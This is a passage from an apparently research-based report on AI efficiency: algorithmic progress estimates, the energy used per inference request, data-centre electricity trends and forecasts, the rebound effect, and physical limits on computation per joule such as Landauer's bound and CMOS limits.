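Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This estimate includes post-training, in which developers teach an already trained model to follow instructions and reason. Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 method, that it assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Dropping that assumption might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

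Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57× a year. The savings evidently overlap, since independent savings would have multiplied to about 44×.

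This is probably too low for leading developers, who have private data and methods and have gained a lot from post-training. But the experiment may also overstate the value of better data at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that large models can make use of mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates, giving priority to one that covers the computation needed to run models, and arrived at an efficiency improvement of 2.5× a year.

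| Source | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | accuracy at recognising images | 1.7× | |
| Ho and colleagues | prediction error | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined test score | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | combined test score | 16× (median) | 60× by weighted average |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | capability in general | 10× | 2× to 50× |
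| Patel and Han | score on ten easy tests | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Tadepalli | several measures, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects only the noise in their experiment, not the uncertainty about whether small public models resemble frontier ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The trend that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when extrapolated over about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines where that gain came from. The researchers removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so here too the gains overlapped. Including published estimates for the improvements they could not test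 brought the total to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Scale seems to explain most of the gap. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a prediction error that small models can achieve, and 29 times less to reach a lower error that requires larger models. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a saving of 352×. Developers gained another 3.7× by correcting the balance between parameters and training data, and 2.6× from improvements that work equally well at any scale. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

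When a method saves more computation in larger training runs, a power limit that stops runs from growing also limits the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new method reduces the computation needed by a factor of 10 in training runs of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 100 in runs of 10²³. A developer adopts it at 10²⁰ and grows to 10²³ over six years without discovering any other improvements. An analyst comparing the developer's models with the old method would find another tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over that period, or about 1.5× a year. If a power shortage had kept the developer at 10²⁰, it would still have the original tenfold saving but no further gain.

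*On the Origin* includes a similar calculation for a series of transformers that differ only in size, with computation growing 4.1× a year. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from growth in computation and would stop when that growth stopped.

A limit would do less harm to new methods. If a developer is held at 10²⁶ operations and someone finds a technique that helps only above 10²⁵, the developer benefits immediately. This doesn't settle how quickly researchers would find such techniques if computation stopped growing.

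The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but not conclusive. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate over a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computation. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 even though training computation grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Progress from better data might continue under a power limit. However, the datasets that Patel and Han tested mostly came from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection. It is an open question how far developers can supplement it with synthetic data, which AI models generate.

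### How developers make models cheaper to run

A model's energy use per request depends on its size, the length of its answer and how the operator runs it. Several techniques reduce this energy use without much loss of quality.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason answers of a given quality have become cheaper, because each time the largest models improve, developers use them to produce better small ones. If so, running costs would eventually fall more slowly if the largest models stopped improving.

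Sparse expert models use only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. The saving at equal quality is smaller, because the conventional model would perform better. *On the Origin* uses a figure of 2× for training, and Byrnes suggests it might be 3×. Different tokens in a large batch need different experts, so the chip may still have to read most of the parameters from memory.

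Speculative decoding works like the multi-token prediction in SemiAnalysis' tests, except that a separate small model drafts the next few tokens. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right. The full model accepts the draft up to the first mistake and then adds one token of its own, so on average each pass produces

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens

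With speculative decoding, the chip reads the parameters once instead of 3.4 times, but it does the arithmetic for five tokens, about 1.5 times as much per token produced. The method therefore saves energy when memory is the bottleneck, even though it produces fewer tokens per FLOP.

Batching can save even more. In tests reported in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), batches of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule as single requests. Caching saves further work but limits the size of a batch. Byrnes writes that this limit pushed the original transformer's utilisation close to zero on long inputs. Later designs cache much less per token.

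Operators can also send easy requests to small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million requests, which software routed to either small models on Apple chips or a large model in a data centre. Routing 80% of the requests correctly used 64% less energy than sending them all to the large model, and routing every request correctly would have used 80% less.

An operator gets most of these savings only once. A company that already uses large batches can't gain another 11-fold by introducing them.

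### Energy per request

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that advances in software and hardware had together cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year in recent years.

Prices have fallen somewhat more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports what it cost to run three tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they found that the price of a given score still fell by about 3× a year.

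*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimates that a typical request to a leading model takes 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60 watt-hours. The study calculates that improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together reduce energy use by 8× to 20×. If the three contributed equally, each would provide a 2× to 2.7× reduction.

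At the IEA's rate of a tenfold fall each year, developers would use up the whole 8× to 20× saving in 11 to 16 months. To sustain that rate for much longer, they would need savings beyond those that Oviedo and colleagues considered.

*Intelligence per Watt* compares the best small model and the best local chip of 2023 with those of 2025. It measures accuracy per watt, which is the share of queries a model answered successfully divided by the chip's average power. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3×, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to models (3.1×) and hardware (1.7×), though this split needs careful reading.

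The success rate rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. The entire "model" gain therefore comes from more correct answers, not from less energy per answer. A perfect score would add only another 1.4×. The paper's figures imply that average power fell from about 290 to 170 watts, which accounts for the 1.7×.

Accuracy per watt ignores time, so a chip that takes twice as long at the same power gets the same score. Accuracy per joule improved 18×, with 3.1× attributed to models and 5.9× to hardware. The hardware figure is the fall in energy per query, some of which may be due to the newer model rather than the chip. All these tests ran one query at a time, so they provide little evidence about efficiency in a busy data centre.

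### Counting each gain once

Energy per task depends on three quantities:

energy per task = tokens per task × operations per token ÷ useful operations per joule

A measured fall in energy per task already includes the gains from better chips, shorter number formats and higher utilisation. Multiplying the IEA's tenfold fall by 1.4× for better chips would count those chip gains twice.

Epoch AI's data on chip sales and inference performance implied that better hardware and shorter formats increased agent work per watt about 2.4× in a year. Dividing a tenfold fall by 2.4 leaves roughly 4× for models and software, not far from the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues found. The agreement may be partly luck, because the periods and tasks differ. The 3× can also include better batching and utilisation, because dividing by hardware prices doesn't remove them.

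Byrnes gives an example of how developers can make the same mistake. A company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. Connecting them all causes delays, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers fix the delays and bring utilisation back to 60%. They could fairly report a gain of 1.5×, but utilisation is no higher than before the purchase. Anyone who multiplies the growth in chips by this 1.5× will overstate the company's progress.

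Byrnes also breaks down the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later, a factor of roughly 600:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware
- 8× from better data.

Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40×, or 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the total fall in cost. Byrnes guessed this breakdown rather than measuring it, but it is close to what Patel and Han found by experiment.

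### Old capabilities and new ones

Matching an old model with less computation is easier than building a better one. Ho and colleagues estimate that 60–95% of the improvement in language models came from larger models and datasets, and only 5–40% from algorithms. A developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations can, for example, distil the resulting model into one that needs less computation, but Epoch AI points out that this does not let the developer build a better model than the original with the same 10²⁵ operations.

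While the price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by 3× to 18× a year, as those models became larger and wrote longer answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on a mathematics test and a programming test, possibly because developers had improved those skills through extra training. A limit on all computation, including training, would probably have slowed progress more, since every model in the comparison came from a period when training runs were growing.

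Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, shift some computation from training to use. *On the Origin* cites an estimate that the change to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, but each answer takes more energy. Oviedo and colleagues put the increase at more than tenfold for long reasoning and for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The IEA writes that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. A thousand times 0.31 watt-hours is 310 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 31 hours.

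Longer answers explain only part of the increase. A long session also needs a larger cache, so fewer users fit on each chip. In the earlier example of a B200 running a model with 70 billion parameters, each user's cache was 1 gigabyte, and 110 users shared the chip at 0.20 joules per token. If each cache grows to 10 gigabytes, only 11 users fit. The chip still reads 180 gigabytes per step but produces a tenth as many tokens, so each token takes 2 joules. If the session also produces ten times as many tokens, it uses 100 times as much energy.

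Oviedo and colleagues calculate that if 10% of requests involve long reasoning, total energy use can more than double. This happens once a long request takes more than 11 times as much energy as an ordinary one, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. But higher energy per request doesn't always mean higher energy per unit of useful work. An agent that finishes a programming job in one request may replace hundreds of short exchanges and use less energy overall.

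## What electricity records show: why power use kept rising as efficiency improved

From 2010 to 2016, data centres in the United States did more computing every year while their electricity use barely changed. By 2024 their electricity use had more than tripled, even though efficiency had kept improving. The main difference is that computing grew faster after 2016.

### The flat years

Most data-centre electricity totals are estimates. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, produce the standard American ones by combining server sales records with assumptions about how much power each server draws.

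Berkeley Lab (2016) reported that growth in consumption slowed in two steps, from 90% between 2000 and 2005 to 24% between 2005 and 2010 and only 4% between 2010 and 2014. Companies bought fewer servers during the 2009 recession, so efficiency was not the only cause. In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated consumption at about 60 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year from 2014 to 2016. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. The 2016 report had estimated 70 TWh for 2014, so even estimates of past consumption can be well off.

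Global figures show how much computing grew in the same period. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, gives these changes from 2010 to 2018:

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26× |
| Network traffic | 11× |
| Compute instances (virtual machines, a rough measure of output) | 6.5× |
| Physical servers | 1.3× |
| Electricity | 1.06× (194 to 205 TWh) |

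Electricity per compute instance fell by a factor of about 6, or 20% a year. Much of the saving came from using fewer servers for the same work. Most servers sat idle most of the time, and an idle server of that era still drew a large share of its full power. Virtualisation let companies run many jobs on one machine, so one server at about 50% utilisation could replace five at about 10%.

Suppose a server's power draw rises linearly with load, from 300 watts when idle to 500 at full load. Five servers at 10% load draw 320 watts each, or 1,600 in total. One server at 50% load does the same work on 400 watts, a quarter as much. Manufacturers also reduced idle power. If that one server drew 150 watts when idle and still drew 500 at full load, it would draw 325 at 50% load.

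Companies moved much of this work into very large "hyperscale" data centres. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* reports that nearly all the growth in American server shipments after 2010 went to such sites. Large operators had more jobs to combine and a stronger incentive to cut their electricity bills. They also cooled their servers more efficiently, for example by keeping hot exhaust air away from the cold intake air. PUE, which measures the overhead of cooling and power delivery, fell by 25% worldwide.

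Efficiency improved much faster than in other key sectors of the world economy, as Koomey notes, but computing output grew about as fast. Output grew 1.26× a year and efficiency 1.25×, so electricity use rose only slightly. If output had grown 2.5× a year, as the computing speed of leading AI supercomputers later did, electricity use would have doubled every year despite the same efficiency gains.

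After the flat period, consumption rose by about 27% between 2016 and 2018, to 76 TWh, according to later estimates by Shehabi and colleagues. They attribute the change to growth in the total number of servers and to the spread of GPU servers for AI. In 2016 Berkeley Lab had projected growth of only 4% between 2014 and 2020.

### Which savings are left

Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that leading AI companies can't repeat the largest saving of the 2010s, moving out of inefficient server rooms, because they already use hyperscale sites. The figures for cooling support this. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American facilities for AI had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, so perfect cooling and power delivery would cut their electricity use by only 13%.

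Idle servers are another matter. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers doing inference will use only 20% of their computing capability on average in 2030, because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy one draws all of it, average power is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

of the rating, and 44% of the electricity goes to servers that are waiting for work. Operators could reduce this waste by giving them training runs or other jobs that can wait for quiet hours. The potential saving is uncertain, however. The 20% utilisation figure comes from conversations with industry experts, who offered no measurements, and the laboratory's previous report had assumed 40%.

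### Current totals and forecasts

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In their central scenario, consumption grows 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 300 TWh. It reaches 649 TWh in 2030, when AI servers account for 55% of the total.

Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the IEA. Total global electricity demand rose 3%, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects data-centre consumption to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, and consumption at AI-focused sites to triple. Tripling in five years means growing 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections to restrain growth in the near term.

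Mytton also lists projections from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation that starts from announced construction projects.

| Forecast | Area | Recent consumption | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| EPRI | US | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 383–793 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 report | US | 183 TWh (2024) | 426 TWh |
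| IEA, 2026 report | world | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |

The central forecasts are hard to reconcile. If Smith and colleagues are right about the United States and the IEA is right about the world, the American share would rise from about half in 2025 to more than two thirds in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between their forecast and the IEA's 2025 forecast to different assumptions about chip shipments.

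In their model, every advanced GPU sold after 2026 draws about as much power as a B300, or as several B300s if it contains more silicon. They reason that factories can make only a limited amount of silicon, and that power rises with its area. A more efficient chip design would therefore increase the computing in this forecast without reducing the electricity use. That is a reasonable guess about how companies will behave, but it is an assumption of the forecast, so the forecast can't be evidence for it.

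Annual consumption also differs from capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's total for all data centres. Actual consumption must have been lower, since many chips sit idle for part of the day and companies bought a lot of them late in the year. Smith and colleagues' forecast of 649 TWh a year is an average of 74 gigawatts. They assume that data centres draw about half of their grid connection capacity on average, so the forecast requires 148 gigawatts of connections.

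### How much growth came from extra watts

A faster supercomputer can use more power, do more with each watt, or both. Pilz and colleagues measured the growth of the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and early 2025:

- Performance grew 2.5× a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7).
- Power grew 2.0× a year (1.6 to 2.2).
- Performance per watt grew 1.34× a year, as the section on chip specifications explained.

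Performance equals power times performance per watt, so performance should grow by 2.0 × 1.34, or about 2.7× a year, rather than the reported 2.5×. Pilz and colleagues fitted a separate trend line to each quantity, so the rates can disagree if data are missing for some systems. Rounding may explain most of the gap, because they also give the doubling time for power as 13 months, which is 1.9× a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 is 2.5.

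Because the factors multiply, we can divide the growth between them fairly by using logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92 and that of 1.34 is 0.29, so efficiency accounts for 0.29 ÷ 0.92 = 32% of the growth and extra power for the other 68%. Using the published 2.0× for power instead raises power's share to 76%. On either figure, more power accounts for about 70% of the growth or slightly more.

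Power use rose mostly because leading systems used more chips. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. Since performance per watt grew only 1.34× a year, power per chip must also have grown about 1.2× a year.

Comparing the largest systems at each end of the period gives a slightly higher share. Summit, a government machine that led in 2019, needed 13 megawatts. Colossus, from Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with more than 50 times the performance and an estimated 300 megawatts. Power grew 23-fold, which accounts for about 80% of the performance growth in logarithmic terms.

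The split has hardly changed since. According to two Epoch AI analyses, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At those rates, computing would double ten times in 70 months and power seven times, so extra power again provides 70% of the growth. The rest comes from efficiency, which improves about 1.4× a year. This is only a rough check, because the site with the most computing capacity isn't always the one with the most power.

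In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment needs about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and power losses add roughly 20%, bringing the total to about 1,240 megawatts, four times as much as Colossus needed 20 months earlier. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028. The largest site's power would then be doubling about every 16 months, much more slowly than in the recent trend. But the list includes only projects already under construction, and companies may still start larger ones.

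### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Economists call this extra demand a rebound effect. If it outweighs the original saving, total energy use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

The result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g and the price of computing falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, demand grows by a factor of g^ε, and energy use changes by a factor of

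g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

Energy use rises if ε is greater than 1. The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles at a company that has been using 100 gigawatt-hours a year.

| Elasticity | Computing sold | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 71 GWh |
| 1 | 2× | 100 GWh |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 141 GWh |

The example assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy needed. That would be wrong for a change that saves only electricity because, as Ostrovsky notes, electricity costs little compared with chips. Suppose electricity makes up 10% of the cost of computing and an operator halves the electricity used per computation. The price falls by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, demand rises by 8%, and energy use falls by 46%.

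However, most efficiency gains in AI also save hardware. An algorithm that needs half as many operations uses half as much chip time, so it nearly halves the total cost. Any large rebound in AI therefore probably comes mainly from cheaper computing overall, and only slightly from cheaper electricity.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Recent figures look like a strong rebound. The IEA reports that energy per AI task fell at least tenfold a year while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by a factor of 1.5. If the tenfold fall applied to everything these sites do, they would have done at least 15 times as much work. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users, so the average user would account for at least five times as much work, through more requests or more demanding ones.

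Price data support the same conclusion. The providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by 5× to 10× a year, so customers may have bought 25 to 50 times as much. If lower prices caused all of that increase, the elasticity would be between 1.7 and 2, well above the level at which energy use starts to rise.

But this estimate is almost certainly too high, because AI models also became more useful and better known. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and over 90% of American AI users use free chatbots. People who pay nothing can't be responding to a lower price, although lower costs could still have contributed to the growth by making it affordable for companies to offer chatbots for free.

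A rival explanation is that companies would have invested heavily in AI even if efficiency had not improved. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of AI supercomputers primarily to a surge in investment, and their data allow a comparison between companies and public bodies. The table assumes that both bought equally efficient AI chips. Pilz and colleagues take the figures for traditional supercomputers from another study, and those figures cover a longer period.

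| Machines | Performance per year | Efficiency per year | Implied power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' AI supercomputers | 2.7× | 1.34× | 2.0× |
| Public AI supercomputers | 1.9× | 1.34× | 1.4× |
| Largest traditional supercomputers | 1.45× | 1.31× | 1.1× |

Efficiency improved at nearly the same rate in all three groups, yet power grew by 10% to 100% a year, depending on the group. Efficiency alone therefore can't explain the surge in AI's electricity use. How much the owners were willing to spend made a large difference. The flat years support the same conclusion, since efficiency improved sixfold while electricity use rose only 6%.

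This doesn't rule out a rebound. A company that sells AI services can earn more when computing gets cheaper, so it has a reason to buy more, while a government laboratory usually has a fixed budget. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produces better AI, which attracts users and then more investment. Efficiency helps keep this cycle going by making each step cheaper.

Colossus shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Efficiency improved 1.34× a year, or almost sixfold in the six years before xAI built it. Without that improvement, a machine of the same speed would have needed about 1.7 gigawatts instead of 300 megawatts. If xAI would have built it regardless of the power required, efficiency saved 1.4 gigawatts. But even in November 2026, no AI data centre had enough power for that machine, so xAI would more likely have built a slower one. In that case, efficiency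 might have saved little electricity or even increased its use. Investment probably drove most of the growth, and cheaper computing probably encouraged some of that investment, but nobody has measured how much.

### Growth without a power limit

All these records come from years when companies could get more power. Even where grid connections were slow, companies often got power another way. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to supply data centres by 2030, although a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand for the supply to be reliable. Companies have evidently been willing to pay a lot to avoid a power limit, but we can learn little from this about how well they would cope with one.

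The forecasts have the same gap. Smith and colleagues leave out major changes in the availability of grid power because they have no data to estimate the effects.

A firm limit on power would make efficiency more valuable. While electricity is cheap compared with chips, a company loses little by wasting some of it. If the company can't get another megawatt, the electricity it saves lets it run more chips. It might accept slower chips, move more work to quiet hours or use smaller models, even where those choices made no financial sense before. A rebound could still increase demand for computing, but it couldn't push electricity use above the limit.

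## What physics allows: Landauer's bound and the limits of transistor chips

Physics limits how far computation per joule can rise. Estimates of how much ordinary transistor chips can still improve range from about 2× to more than 1,000×. Researchers agree on the basic physics but disagree, mainly about wires, voltages and chip design.

### The minimum heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty about the state of a system:

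S = −k × (p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible states, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

- A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of −k × (½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = k ln 2.
- Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Only one state is then possible, so the entropy is zero.
- Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
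- Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q ÷ T when they absorb heat Q. The heat must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Landauer's bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10²⁰ bits, the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the bound in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead in water. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps and pushed the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. The more slowly they did this, the less heat they measured. The average heat approached kT ln 2 but did not fall below it.

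### Why chips use about 30 million times as much

Nvidia's B300 is useful for comparison because it is fast at 4-bit arithmetic, but sources disagree about its power. In the version for eight-GPU servers, each GPU does 13.5 × 10¹⁵ dense FP4 operations a second, according to NVIDIA (2025). SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the same speed and a thermal design power of 1,200 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 1,400 watts for the version that Nvidia pairs with its own processors. Del Sozzo and colleagues extrapolated their figure of 1,100 watts from the server version.

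Dividing each of the B300's speeds by its corresponding power gives between 1.07 and 1.23 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The 1,200-watt figure gives 1.125 × 10¹³, or 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is 31 million times kT ln 2.

This ratio is a poor measure of the room for improvement, because an operation is not the same as an erasure. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, goes through one of Landauer's examples, the AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits. A gate that keeps the output and discards the inputs loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least 0.82 kT of heat.

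The loss can also be far below one bit. DeBenedictis and colleagues analysed an artificial synapse, a memory cell that changes only when it receives new data. In their example, 1% of inputs address the cell and 1% of those differ from what it already holds. The minimum heat is then 0.0006 kT per step, about a thousandth of kT ln 2.

Forethought estimates that each 8-bit operation in AI arithmetic erases about 10 bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 9 million times the B300's 8-bit rating.

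No ordinary chip could get close to Landauer's bound, because heat makes electrons move at random and can turn a 0 into a 1. If an energy barrier E separates the two states, the chance that heat carries the bit over the barrier is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. Suppose a chip has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, like an H100, and each transistor has one chance to fail per clock cycle. The chip would make about 600 errors a second with barriers of 40 kT, but with barriers of 100 kT it would probably not make one in the age of the universe.

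*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum energy for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, each time a transistor switches. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so chips for running them could use less.

### An estimate from transistors and wires

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate the best efficiency that conventional chips could ever reach. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all digital chips. They added up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

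energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy Q of switching a transistor, multiplied by the number of transistors N that switch. The second is the energy of charging and discharging the wires between transistors, assuming one wire per switch, with capacitance c per metre, length L and supply voltage V.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Middle of the range (log scale) |
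|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre, c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

The estimate of N starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical chip only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle, which gives 30. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for ten times as many transistors to control the multiplier, with all of them switching.

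With the middle values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together give 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because the two energies add up, so a high value for either is enough to make the chip inefficient.

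They left out leakage current because it is tiny in the upright "fin" transistors that came into use in the 2010s. Eighty billion of these would waste about 0.01 watts, compared with 520 watts for older flat transistors. They note that leakage stays this low only if the voltage is high enough. At 0.1 volts, the bottom of their range, a transistor that is off still conducts at least 1/48 as much current as one that is on.

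The central estimate is 420 times the B300's rating, or 380 to 440 times with the other power figures. At 1.4× a year, the long-run rate of improvement for AI chips, closing that gap would take about 18 years. Nvidia's newer Rubin is about twice as efficient as the B300 at 8 bits, which may already account for two of those years.

The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 5 in either direction, which puts the headroom between about 80× and 2,100×. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same limit with a two-standard-deviation range of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per joule, or 14 to 8,900 times the B300's efficiency.

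Ho and colleagues themselves reported headroom of about 200×, because they started from the H100's 16-bit speed. They assumed the energy per operation grows with the square of the bit count, so the limit at 16 bits is a sixteenth of the limit at 4 bits, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. By this method the B300 has about 160× left at 16 bits, or 15 years of improvement. The square rule implies that 4-bit operations are 16 times as efficient as 16-bit ones, but on the B300 they are only 6 times as efficient.

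Other papers have sometimes misreported the estimate. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites Ho and colleagues for a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation. Their central estimate is 0.21 femtojoules, and the B300 is already below the supposed floor at 89 femtojoules.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out memory. The only wires it includes are the short ones inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, according to the same paper, so reading a 4-bit number takes about 20. At the B300's efficiency, a chip has to use each number about 225 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the reading. At the estimated limit, that rises to 94,000 times. Unless memory improves too, generating text for a few users at a time would never come near the limit.

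### The argument that chips are ten times from the limit

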